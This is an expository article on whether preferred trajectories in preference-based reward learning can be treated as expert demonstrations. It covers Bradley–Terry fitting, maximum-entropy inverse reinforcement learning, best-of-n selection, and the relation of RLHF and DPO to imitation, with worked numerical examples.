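# Can preferred trajectories be treated as expert behaviour in preference-based reward learning?

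## What is a preferred trajectory, and what would make it expert behaviour?

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot or a language model, on people's judgements of which of two examples of its behaviour is better. It suits tasks where people can recognise a good result but cannot write down a formula for one. An algorithm fits a numerical reward to many such judgements, and the agent then learns to collect as much of that reward as it can. Some analyses and algorithms also treat the preferred examples as samples of what an expert would do. Whether this is justified depends on what can be inferred from a person's choice between two examples.

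A robot should reach a goal on the far side of a room without crossing the rug. At each step, the robot is in a state (its position) and takes an action (a move in some direction). Its policy gives the probability of each action in each state. A trajectory is the full sequence of states and actions in one run, and a segment is a continuous part of a trajectory. The reward function assigns a number to each step, and the return is the sum of those numbers over a trajectory. If the true reward is 5 for reaching the goal and −1 for each square of rug the robot steps on, then walking around the rug earns a return of 5, stepping on one corner square earns 4, walking straight across four squares earns 1, and never leaving the start earns 0.

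The same terms apply to language models. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes text generation as a decision process in which the state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the next state is the old text with the token added. A trajectory is then a whole response to a prompt. No fixed rule scores how helpful a response is, so the reward has to come from people's choices.

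### Fitting a reward to comparisons

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) set out the standard method, using it to train simulated robots and Atari players without showing the algorithm the true reward. The algorithm cut the policy's runs into clips of one or two seconds, and contractors chose between two clips at a time. They had a one- or two-sentence description of the task and took three to five seconds per choice, and each task needed between half an hour and five hours of human time. The contractors did not have to be good at the task. One stated aim was to handle behaviour that people can recognise but not necessarily demonstrate, such as the movement of a robot with many joints and a very non-human shape.

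To turn choices into a reward, Christiano and colleagues assumed that the judge follows the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 proposal for scoring items from paired comparisons. Write $\hat R(\tau)$ for the sum of the estimated rewards over a segment $\tau$, its partial return. The probability that the judge prefers segment 1 to segment 2 is

$$\hat P(\tau^1 \succ \tau^2) = \frac{\exp \hat R(\tau^1)}{\exp \hat R(\tau^1) + \exp \hat R(\tau^2)}.$$

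Only the difference between the two sums matters, as only the difference between two players' Elo ratings matters in predicting a chess game. In the rug example, a judge of this kind prefers the walk around the rug to the march across it 98% of the time (a difference of 4), but prefers it to the clipped corner only 73% of the time (a difference of 1). The algorithm then looks for the reward that makes the recorded choices most probable, by minimising

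$$-\sum \left[\mu(1)\log \hat P(\tau^1 \succ \tau^2) + \mu(2)\log \hat P(\tau^2 \succ \tau^1)\right],$$

where $\mu$ puts all its weight on the segment the judge chose, or half on each if the judge called them equal. Pairs the judge could not compare drop out of the data. Christiano and colleagues also built in a 10% chance that the judge answers at random, because people go on making some mistakes even when one clip is far better.

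The formula assumes that judges compare sums of reward, which they may not do, but it is still used. For language models, the loss on one pair is usually $-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the chosen response and $y_l$ is the rejected one. In robotics, *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (2025) uses the same loop of showing pairs to an annotator, fitting a reward and improving the policy.

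Supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation (DPO) both train a language model without a separate reward model. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce given responses by raising the probability of each token in them. DPO trains the model directly on preference pairs. Some algorithms that start from preferences amount to imitating the preferred data, and for those it matters a great deal whether that data is expert behaviour.

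### Demonstrations and the maximum-entropy expert

A demonstration is a trajectory produced by someone who is trying to do the task well. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from demonstrations, usually under a strong assumption. McGill University's lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning. Learning Decisions from Preferences* assume that the trajectories come from an optimal expert, so the task is to find a reward under which the expert's policy earns at least as much, on average, as every other policy. This condition does not determine a unique reward. A reward of zero at every step, for example, makes every policy optimal and so fits any demonstration.

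Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, resolved the ambiguity with a probabilistic expert. They described each trajectory by counts of its features (miles of motorway, number of left turns) and asked for a distribution over trajectories that matches the average counts in the demonstrations and otherwise shows no preference among paths. When actions have predictable results, the answer is

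$$P(\tau) = \frac{\exp R(\tau)}{Z},$$

where $Z$ adds up $\exp R$ over all possible trajectories. Trajectories with equal returns are equally likely, and a higher return makes a trajectory exponentially more likely. If the robot's four routes were the only ones possible, such an expert would behave like this:

| Trajectory | Squares of rug | Reaches the goal | Return | Expert's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
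| Around the rug | 0 | yes | 5 | 71.8% |
| Clips a corner | 1 | yes | 4 | 26.4% |
| Straight across | 4 | yes | 1 | 1.3% |
| Stays at the start | 0 | no | 0 | 0.5% |

So this expert makes mistakes. It steps on the rug more than a quarter of the time, though it rarely does anything really bad. Ziebart and colleagues needed a model that allowed for such mistakes because their data came from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers and covered over 100,000 miles of ordinary driving. On held-out trips, their model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's route, compared with 72.4% for a model that picked the fastest route.

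The word "expert" causes some confusion here. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) uses it for the person who evaluates trajectories that an algorithm has produced. In inverse reinforcement learning, the expert is the one who acts. "Expert preferences" can therefore be good judgements of trajectories that are not expert behaviour.

Wirth and colleagues also connect the two settings by noting that a demonstration can be read as a comparison in which the demonstrator prefers the demonstrated trajectory to all others.

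### Two trajectories or all of them

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, turned this bridge into a general framework. In their account a person who gives feedback picks one option from a choice set $C$, the options open to that person, and picks noisily in favour of higher reward:

$$P(\tau^* \mid r, C) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta R(\tau^*)\big)}{\sum_{\tau \in C}\exp\big(\beta R(\tau)\big)}.$$

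The coefficient $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the best option. At zero the choice is random, and as $\beta$ grows the best option wins every time. (For feedback such as spoken instructions the framework also needs a function that translates the choice into trajectories. For comparisons and demonstrations no translation is needed.)

$C$ contains the two trajectories shown in a comparison, or every trajectory the person could have produced in a demonstration. With $\beta = 1$, the two-element set gives the Bradley–Terry model and the full set gives Ziebart's expert, so the two models have the same numerator but sum over different sets in the denominator. The full set is an idealisation, because a person in an environment with chance events cannot select a whole trajectory in advance. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues,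 2022) makes this point and instead models a demonstration as a sequence of choices between actions.

The rug example shows why the difference matters. Suppose the algorithm knows that the reward has the form (weight for rug) × (squares of rug) + (weight for goal) × (1 if the robot arrives), and has to learn the two weights. Suppose also that the person always prefers the trajectory with the higher reward, so each choice gives an inequality that the weights must satisfy.

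- The judge prefers the walk around the rug to the march across it. Both trajectories reach the goal, so the goal term cancels, and what remains is that the weight for rug cannot be positive. Half of all candidate rewards survive, including ones on which arriving is bad.
- The same walk around the rug arrives as a demonstration. Now it must also do at least as well as staying at the start, which touches no rug either. So the weight for the goal cannot be negative, and only a quarter of the candidates survive.

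Jeon and colleagues show the same thing in a grid world with a third feature, getting the rug dirty. There, the comparison rules out only the reward functions that favour walking on the rug, while the demonstration also rules out those that penalise the goal or favour a dirty rug.

This claim is about one observation at a time. In tests on small grid worlds, Jeon and colleagues found it better to ask for demonstrations early, when the reward is still very uncertain, and for comparisons later, for fine-tuning. Ghosal and colleagues found that when people act very suboptimally, comparisons are more informative than demonstrations, even at the same $\beta$. The ranking can also reverse with unlimited data. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved that unlimited Bradley–Terry comparisons of complete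 trajectories determine every trajectory's return up to a shared constant, whereas unlimited demonstrations from an optimal policy determine little beyond which actions are optimal in the states it visits. The extra information comes from how often the judge errs on a pair, which depends on how far apart the two returns are. A judge who never erred would reveal only the order of the returns, so the result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise.

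None of this justifies replacing one choice set with the other. Suppose the robot is still clumsy, and the judge has to choose between the march across the rug and the robot that never moves. A judge who follows the true reward picks the march, 1 against 0. The true reward is consistent with this choice when it is treated as a comparison. Treating it as a demonstration implies that the march is at least as good as the walk around the rug, so stepping on the rug must carry no penalty or be rewarded, which rules out the true reward. The noisy version doesn't rule it out, but at $\beta = 1$ the true reward gives this choice a probability of 73% when the set has two members and only 1.3% when it has four. Ghosal and colleagues proved that if a person's choice is not the best in the assumed set, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed $\beta$ rises. At $\beta = 2$,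 the 1.3% falls to about 0.03%.

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied this type of error using demonstrations from a restricted set rather than pairs. In their example, a shopper notices only the expensive, flashy packet of peanuts and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered the cheap, larger packet infers a taste for flashy packaging. In randomised grid-world trials, the median loss was zero for every kind of mismatch they tried. But there were some bad cases, and in the worst of them the inference moved towards the opposite of the true reward. The trials may also make reading comparisons as demonstrations look safer than it is, because every trajectory in their random sets was optimal for at least one candidate reward, and clips from a half-trained robot may not be.

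### Three claims in one phrase

"The preferred trajectories are expert behaviour" can mean any of these:

1. Each preferred trajectory is better than the one it was paired with.
2. Each preferred trajectory is near-optimal, meaning that its return is close to the best anyone could get.
3. The preferred trajectories, taken together, occur about as often as they would if an expert had produced them.

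The data record only a judge's opinion that the preferred trajectory is better than its rival. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the clipped corner beats the walk around the rug in 27% of comparisons. Real labels can be less reliable than the model implies. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) observes that human labels often disagree with true rewards on standard control tasks, so many poor trajectories are labelled "preferred". The two clips in a pair also generally begin in different states, so a robot that starts already past the rug may win because of its starting position, regardless of its policy.

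Judging whether a trajectory is near-optimal requires knowing the best achievable return, which a preference pair does not provide. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, define a policy's suboptimality gap as the best achievable average return minus the policy's return. For single trajectories, the march across the rug has a gap of 4 and the clipped corner a gap of 1. Yet the march wins most of its comparisons with the motionless robot, and the corner loses most of its comparisons with the walk around. A preferred trajectory can therefore be far from optimal, and a rejected one can be nearly as good as an expert's. Kim and colleagues add that even in inverse reinforcement learning, where people are trying to do the task, there are often several imperfect demonstrators, so there is frequently no optimal expert.

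The claim about the data as a whole concerns frequencies, so it can be false even when every trajectory is excellent. If there are equally good routes to the left and right of the rug, the maximum-entropy expert uses both equally often, but a data set might contain only the left one. The frequencies can also be badly wrong. If every pair compares the march with the motionless robot, about 73% of the preferred trajectories are marches, 27% are robots that never moved, and none goes around the rug. Frequencies matter because, as Sun and van der Schaar describe it, imitation learning and inverse reinforcement learning both try to match the distribution of the expert's behaviour. Kim and colleagues point out that fitting a reward by maximum likelihood tends to give high reward to whatever occurs often, whether or not it is any good.

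Researchers sometimes build a data set so that the preferred trajectories are known in advance to be expert-like, or at least successful. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) trained one policy to handle the larger of two cubes and another to handle the smaller, then made 1,000 pairs per task in which the segment from the larger-cube policy was always preferred, so the preferred data are expert-like by construction. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) includes a test on real robot data in which each pair joins a successful trajectory to a failed one and the success gets the preferred label. A successful trajectory can still be slow or clumsy, though, and many of the tasks had far more failures than successes to draw on. In both cases, the justification comes from knowing who or what produced each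 trajectory. The labels alone would not show this. Christiano and colleagues had no such justification for the pairs they showed their contractors, because both clips came from the policy still in training, and early on both were probably poor.

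## How close is the preferred data, taken as a whole, to what an expert would do?

A judge who picks the better of two poor clips still shifts the data towards better behaviour. The size of this shift depends mostly on the sampling policy, which is the policy or mixture of policies that produced the trajectories.

### The distribution of winners

Suppose an algorithm draws both members of each pair independently from one sampling policy, which gives trajectory $\tau$ the probability $\mu(\tau)$. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, point out that many open-source preference data sets for language models take both responses from the same distribution. The win rate of a trajectory is the probability that the judge prefers it to another random draw from the sampling policy:

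$$w(\tau) = \sum_{\tau'} \mu(\tau')\,P(\tau \succ \tau').$$

A trajectory can become a winner in two ways. The algorithm draws it first and it beats the second draw, or the algorithm draws it second and it beats the first. Each has probability $\mu(\tau)w(\tau)$, so the preferred data follows the distribution

$$p_{\text{preferred}}(\tau) = 2\,\mu(\tau)\,w(\tau),$$

and the rejected data follows $2\mu(\tau)(1-w(\tau))$. This holds for any judge, whether or not the Bradley–Terry model describes their choices. If the two draws are not independent, the same reasoning works with a win rate against the rivals that a trajectory actually meets, which is how Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, define it.

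One comparison can at most double a trajectory's probability, because its win rate cannot exceed 1. If the sampling policy produces a perfect run once in a thousand attempts, perfect runs are at most two in a thousand of the winners, even if the judge makes no mistakes. Similarly, if 90% of the sampled trajectories are poor, 81% of the pairs contain two poor trajectories, so at least 81% of the winners are poor.

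The maximum-entropy expert, by contrast, produces each trajectory in proportion to $\exp R(\tau)$, regardless of the sampling policy. The two distributions are easy to confuse because a Bradley–Terry judge chooses within a pair as this expert would if those two trajectories were the only options, as *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) also derives. They differ because the sampling policy determines which pairs the judge sees.

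### A worked example

In a small example, a weak sampling policy produces trajectories A, B and C with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and their returns are 2, 1 and 0. A Bradley–Terry judge prefers the better trajectory 73% of the time when the returns differ by 1 and 88% of the time when they differ by 2, and picks at random between two copies of the same trajectory. A's win rate against a trajectory drawn from the same policy is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.73 + 0.6 × 0.88, or about 0.80.

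| Trajectory | Return | Sampling policy | Win rate | Preferred data | Rejected data | Maximum-entropy expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.67 |
| B | 1 | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| C | 0 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.09 |

The worst trajectory, C, is the most common winner. It wins about 471 of 1,000 pairs, and 360 of those wins are against another C. Discarding comparisons between identical trajectories helps a little, but the remaining winners are 28% A, 52% B and 21% C, which is still far from the expert. In practice this is rarely an option, because C usually stands for a large group of different runs that are all about equally bad, so the pairs within it aren't duplicates.

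Suppose someone treats the winners as demonstrations from a maximum-entropy expert. Such an expert's log probability of producing a trajectory is the trajectory's return minus a constant, so the inferred reward is, up to a constant, the log of how often the trajectory appears among the winners. With C fixed at 0, B gets −0.24 and A gets −1.08. This reverses the true order, and an agent that maximised the inferred reward would produce C every time. If the sampling policy produced all three equally often, the inferred order would be correct, but the gap between A and C would be only 0.87 instead of 2.

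With enough pairs, fitting the Bradley–Terry model to the same comparisons recovers the correct values of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C, up to a constant added to all three. A meets C in about 120 of the 1,000 pairs and wins 106 of them, so its odds of winning are about 7.4 to 1. The logarithm of 7.4 is about 2, which is the gap between A and C. The same calculation gives a gap of 1 between A and B and between B and C. The sampling policy affects how often two trajectories meet, and so how precise the estimate is, but not the odds when they do meet.

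This assumes that the judge follows the Bradley–Terry model. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that when no Bradley–Terry reward fits the preferences exactly, the best-fitting reward depends on the sampling distribution. Suppose judges prefer X to Y 60% of the time, X to Z 60% of the time, and Y to Z 99% of the time. If almost every sampled trajectory is a Z, the fitted reward ranks Y above X because Y beats Z by much more than X does, even though judges usually prefer X to Y. If almost every one is a Y, the fitted reward ranks X highest. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for identity preference optimisation, a relative of DPO that does not assume Bradley–Terry. For some consistent sets of preferences, changing the sampling distribution can put the best response in any position of the learned ranking except last. So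 the comparison-based reading still depends partly on the sampling policy, though it avoids the much larger error in the A, B, C example.

### How much better the winners are

Zhang and Ranganath also worked out how often a winner beats a fresh draw from the sampling policy:

$$0.5 + 2\,\mathrm{Var}_{\mu}\big[w(\tau)\big].$$

The improvement from picking winners depends on how much win rates vary among the sampled trajectories. If the trajectories are all equally good, there is no improvement. In the example, the winners beat a newly sampled trajectory 54% of the time, compared with 72% for the maximum-entropy expert.

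The formula seems to describe real training fairly well. Zhang and Ranganath relabelled the pairs in two public data sets with a judge model, so that they knew the true preference probabilities, and then trained Pythia, a 2.8-billion-parameter language model, on the preferred responses. The observed win rates were in line with the predicted ones.

A judge can also choose among more than two. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the algorithm draws $n$ trajectories and keeps the best. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, derived the resulting distribution for a judge who never errs and never sees ties:

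$$p_n(\tau) = F(\tau)^n - F^-(\tau)^n,$$

where $F(\tau)$ is the probability that a random draw is no better than $\tau$, and $F^-(\tau)$ is the probability that it is strictly worse. The difference between $F$ and $F^-$ is just $\mu(\tau)$, and since neither exceeds 1, $p_n(\tau)$ is at most $n\,\mu(\tau)$. For two draws this is the doubling limit again. In the A, B, C example the winners would be:

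| How the winner is chosen | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 2, judge never errs | 0.19 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Best of 10, judge never errs | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.01 |
| Best of 30, judge never errs | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Best of very many, noisy judge | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Maximum-entropy expert | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |

The noisy judge in the fourth row picks each option with probability proportional to $\exp R$, which is the Bradley–Terry model extended to more than two options. With this judge, adding more draws eventually stops bringing the winners closer to expert behaviour, because their distribution approaches one proportional to $\mu(\tau)\exp R(\tau)$, which still depends on the sampling policy $\mu$.

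Even with a perfect judge, the winners never match the maximum-entropy expert exactly. At ten draws they come fairly close, but with more draws they concentrate on A more than that expert does, as a strictly optimal policy would. Whether the winners count as expert behaviour therefore depends on whether the expert is taken to be maximum-entropy or strictly optimal.

A cleverer selection method probably couldn't do much better than best-of-$n$ without moving further from the sampling policy. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) compared best-of-$n$ with every other distribution equally far from the sampling policy, measuring distance by KL divergence (the average log ratio between two distributions' probabilities). Best-of-$n$ came within one percentage point of the highest win rate possible at the same distance.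 Beirami and colleagues showed that this distance is at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is 0.19 for two draws. The expert in the table is at a distance of 1.04, which winners cannot reach with fewer than seven draws each.

### When the winners do approach expert behaviour

The simplest case is a sampling policy that is already close to expert. If the maximum-entropy expert itself produced both members of each pair, the winners would be 79% A, 18% B and 3% C. They would be slightly better on average than the expert's own trajectories, but A would be overrepresented. Treating the winners as demonstrations would therefore give the correct reward order but widen the reward gap between A and C from 2 to about 3.1.

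A very large $n$ also works if the judge is reliable and the sampling policy sometimes produces expert behaviour. Both conditions are hard to meet. When the judge is a learned reward model, its reliability improves slowly with more data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) used ten reward models, trained on different numbers of comparisons, to pick the best of $N$ responses. The gain in true reward, measured with a separate "gold" reward, grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises that square root by only 41%.

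*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) explicitly requires coverage, meaning that the reference policy must put enough probability on high-reward responses. A trajectory that the sampling policy never produces can't become the preferred one, however many draws are taken. If the policy produces it once in a thousand attempts, it takes about 700 draws to have an even chance of seeing it at least once.

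Finally, an expert may have produced the preferred item directly. The two-fold limit does not apply then, because the preferred item began as a demonstration and the rejected item came from a different source. Even so, the expert's action can be treated as expert behaviour only in the situation where the expert took it. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025) describes a driving agent that a human can override. When the human steps in, the method marks the human's action as preferred and the agent's as rejected, and copies this pair to the states it predicts the car would reach next. A policy that imitated only these preferred actions did worse than one that imitated the human's original demonstrations, probably because a correction that is right at one moment can be wrong a second later.

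### Who produces the preferred items in practice

In control tasks, the trajectories usually come from the agent in training, as in the loop that *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) describes. Simulated studies often do something similar. In *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026), behaviour policies generated both trajectories, and a simulated Bradley–Terry judge picked the winner based on their returns. The drone study *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* always picks the trajectory with the higher total under a handcrafted reward. This removes the judge's noise, but the trajectories still depend on the policy that generated them.

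The cube-handling study, *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, is an exception because its preferred segments came from a policy trained to do the desired task. For the camera-image experiments, the researchers replaced the trained policies with motion-planning programs, one per cube, and made 500 pairs for each task.

For language models the sources are more varied. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, sorted the common recipes by where the responses come from and who labels them, and built data sets of each kind from 60,000 prompts:

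- One model writes five responses, and a reward model picks the best and the worst. The preferred response is then a best-of-five winner, so it can be at most five times as common as in the model's ordinary output.
- Two different models write one response each, and a reward model picks the winner. With Gemma-2-9B and the weaker Mistral-7B as the two writers, about 70% of the winners came from Gemma.
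- Two different models write one response each, and the stronger model's response always counts as preferred. Huang and Goyal used the same pairs here, so the reward model would have reversed about three labels in ten.

None of these recipes requires the preferred response to be good in absolute terms. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that sometimes every response to a prompt is wrong. He describes how UltraFeedback, a widely used data set, takes the highest-rated of several responses and pairs it with a randomly chosen lower-rated one. The quality of the preferred response therefore depends on which models generated the responses.

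The models that write the responses have become much better. Lambert recalls that people were once the only source of responses good enough for training, and that within a year or two, around the time of GPT-4, models wrote better ones. Preferred responses to routine questions may therefore now be near-expert because the sampling policy is strong, and the rejected ones may be nearly as good. It is harder to know what data goes into the largest commercial models. Lambert calls rejection sampling, or fine-tuning a model on its own top-scoring responses, one of the most widely used and least documented methods in the field. Successful versions have used 10 to 30 or more responses per prompt, which limits how much more common they can make a rare, excellent answer.

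In mathematics and similar subjects, a program can check the final answer, so developers can pair a correct response with an incorrect one. The preferred response then has a correct final answer, rather than merely being better than the alternative. But the correct responses still come from the sampling policy. If nine in ten of them use a clumsy method, most of the preferred responses will too.

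## Do the learning algorithms treat preferred data as expert data?

When the sampling policy is weak, most trajectories that win comparisons are far from expert behaviour, but this does more harm to an algorithm that copies them than to one that uses them as one side of a comparison. Sun and van der Schaar's survey distinguishes methods that learn from recorded behaviour (imitation learning and inverse reinforcement learning) from methods that learn from preferences. Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF* that this distinction is superficial. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) is the standard procedure of fitting a reward to comparisons and then training a language model on it. They analyse it as imitation learning, with the chosen responses in the expert's place.

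### From imitation to the Bradley–Terry loss

The second stage of RLHF trains a policy $\pi$ to collect reward without moving far from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the model from which training starts. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\big[r(\tau)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\beta$ is now a penalty weight, unrelated to the reliability coefficient in the earlier formula for noisy choices. The best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)\exp(r(\tau)/\beta)$, so every reward function corresponds to a policy.

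Xiao and colleagues use this correspondence in reverse. They write down a policy in terms of an unknown reward,

$$\pi_r(\tau) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)\exp r(\tau)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{\tau}\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)\exp r(\tau),$$

which physicists would call an energy-based model, and they fit it as an imitation learner would. That means minimising the forward KL divergence from the distribution of chosen responses, $p_+$, to $\pi_r$. The forward divergence averages over the chosen responses, so minimising it makes those responses as probable as possible, exactly as supervised fine-tuning does. For one chosen response $\tau^+$ the loss is, apart from a term that doesn't involve the reward,

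$$-r(\tau^+) + \log \sum_{\tau}\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)\exp r(\tau).$$

The sum runs over every possible response, so nobody can compute it. Xiao and colleagues replace the reference policy inside the sum with one that gives probability ½ to each of the two responses in the pair. The loss becomes

$$-r(\tau^+) + \log\left(\tfrac12 e^{r(\tau^+)} + \tfrac12 e^{r(\tau^-)}\right) = -\log\sigma\big(r(\tau^+) - r(\tau^-)\big) - \log 2,$$

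where $\tau^-$ is the rejected response. This is the Bradley–Terry loss with a constant subtracted, so fitting a reward to comparisons and imitating the chosen responses seem to be the same computation.

Because $\pi_r$ is expensive to sample from, Xiao and colleagues train an ordinary model to match it by minimising the reverse KL divergence, which averages over the trained model's own responses. This is equivalent to maximising the reward-minus-penalty objective above. They conclude that when $\beta = 1$, the chosen distribution, $\pi_r$ and the trained model are all the same at the optimum.

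### Testing the two-response step

The conclusion depends on replacing the sum, which is the only step that isn't exact. The earlier example with trajectories A, B and C (returns 2, 1 and 0, sampling probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6) shows the effect. The Bradley–Terry loss recovers the true returns from these comparisons. With the sampling policy as the reference policy and $\beta = 1$, RLHF therefore maximises the true reward and gives A, B and C probabilities of about 0.34, 0.38 and 0.28. Imitation ends at the chosen distribution, which is 0.16, 0.37 and 0.47.

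Imitation with the full sum would also learn a different reward, $r = \log(p_+/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. This puts A 0.71 above C and B 0.45 above C, which is much too small compared with the true gaps of 2 and 1. The order is right, whereas treating the winners as a maximum-entropy expert's demonstrations reversed it, because dividing by the reference policy removes the credit that C got just for being common.

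The two losses differ because of the logarithm. When the reference policy produced both responses, the average of $e^{r}$ over the pair is an unbiased estimate of $Z$, but its logarithm underestimates $\log Z$ on average. With rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the true $\log Z$ is 0.77 and the pair-based estimate averages 0.60. With the imitation rewards of 0.71, 0.45 and 0, the true value is 0.24 and the estimate averages 0.22. Spreading the rewards out therefore raises the log term less in the pair loss than in the full-sum loss, so the pair loss is lowest at wider reward gaps. If the algorithm instead estimated the sum from a large batch of fresh reference responses, the error would vanish and training would reproduce the chosen distribution.

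The difference extends beyond the three-trajectory example. When both trajectories in a pair come from the reference policy, the distribution of chosen trajectories is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)\,w(\tau)$, where $w$ is the win rate, while the RLHF policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)\exp R(\tau)$. Under the Bradley–Terry model, win rates are proportional to $\exp R$ only if all returns are equal. For small differences in return, the log of the win rate rises about half as fast as the return, so choosing winners resembles reward maximisation with a penalty weight of about 2. In the example, the A–C gap corresponds to a weight of 2.8 and the B–C gap to 2.2, so no single weight reproduces the distribution of winners exactly.

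Xiao and colleagues ask why supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses works worse than RLHF if the two have the same target. They answer that with limited data and computing, the forward divergence spreads probability over everything in the data, while the reverse divergence concentrates it on high-reward responses. That may well be part of the reason, but in the example the targets themselves differ. Even with unlimited data, the imitator's average return is 0.69 and the RLHF policy's is 1.06.

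### From two options to all of them

The pair loss comes closer to imitation as the judge sees more options. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) analysed judges who rank $K$ responses. They assumed the Plackett–Luce model, in which the judge picks the top response as the noisy best-of-$n$ judge does, then picks the second from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on. They point out that maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning fits the same model, except that nobody asks the person to choose and the options are all the trajectories that start in the same state.

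Jeon and colleagues consider choices from a pair and from the full set. The $K$-wise model also covers choices from sets of sizes in between, and these cases show when Xiao and colleagues' equivalence holds. In the example, the proportions of winners from ten options are 0.29 for A, 0.39 for B and 0.32 for C. As $K$ grows, these proportions approach the RLHF policy for $\beta = 1$.

As $K$ goes to infinity, the sum over the $K$ options becomes equivalent to the sum over the whole reference policy, so imitating the winners is the same as maximising the reward. The claimed equivalence therefore holds for a judge who chooses noisily from a very large number of samples, but a judge who sees only two is far from this limit.

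Zhu and colleagues keep the number of options in a ranking, $K$, small because people can't rank very many, and they cite a recommendation of no more than seven. They also compare two ways of using a ranking. To train InstructGPT, an early RLHF model, OpenAI split each ranking into all its $K(K-1)/2$ pairs and applied the Bradley–Terry loss to each. Fitting the probability of the full ranking instead converges to the same reward with less variance when there is plenty of data. Lambert notes that Starling 7B and 34B, early and popular RLHF models, were trained with a $K$-wise loss of this kind.

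Zhu and colleagues also bound the error for demonstrations. For pairwise comparisons, their bound on the error in $d$ reward weights shrinks roughly as $\sqrt{d/n}$ with $n$ comparisons. For maximum-entropy demonstrations, the bound is also multiplied by the number of possible trajectories from the starting state, which is extremely large for text. This is only an upper limit, so it doesn't prove that demonstrations are less informative than comparisons. They suggest that splitting each demonstration into comparisons with every alternative might improve the bound.

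### When the pairs are independent draws

There is also a kind of pair for which two options are enough to make the equivalence exact. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, asked which policy minimises the DPO loss when the preferred item comes from a distribution $p_+$ and the rejected item comes, independently, from another distribution $p_-$. Their answer is

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(\tau) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)\left(\frac{p_+(\tau)}{p_-(\tau)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

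The fraction is the density ratio: how much more common a trajectory is among the preferred items than among the rejected ones.

Pan and colleagues prove this by setting the derivative of the loss to zero, but counting pairs gives the same result. Take any two trajectories $a$ and $b$. The data contain a pair with $a$ preferred and $b$ rejected with probability $p_+(a)p_-(b)$, and the opposite pair with probability $p_+(b)p_-(a)$. Among the pairs made up of these two trajectories, $a$ is therefore the preferred one in a share

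$$\frac{p_+(a)p_-(b)}{p_+(a)p_-(b) + p_+(b)p_-(a)} = \sigma\big(s(a) - s(b)\big), \qquad s(\tau) = \log\frac{p_+(\tau)}{p_-(\tau)}.$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with $s$ in place of the return. DPO scores each trajectory by $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, and its loss is lowest when the preference probabilities implied by these scores match the observed shares. At that optimum, the score equals $s$ plus a constant, and solving for $\pi$ gives the theorem.

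Pan and colleagues stress that the result holds whether or not the judge follows the Bradley–Terry model. This is correct but less general than it sounds, because independent draws always produce data that fit Bradley–Terry exactly. Suppose a judge always prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Each option wins some pairs and loses others, so independent draws would sometimes pair a preferred Y with a rejected X. The judge's data never contain such a pair, so no choice of $p_+$ and $p_-$ can reproduce them, and the theorem doesn't apply.

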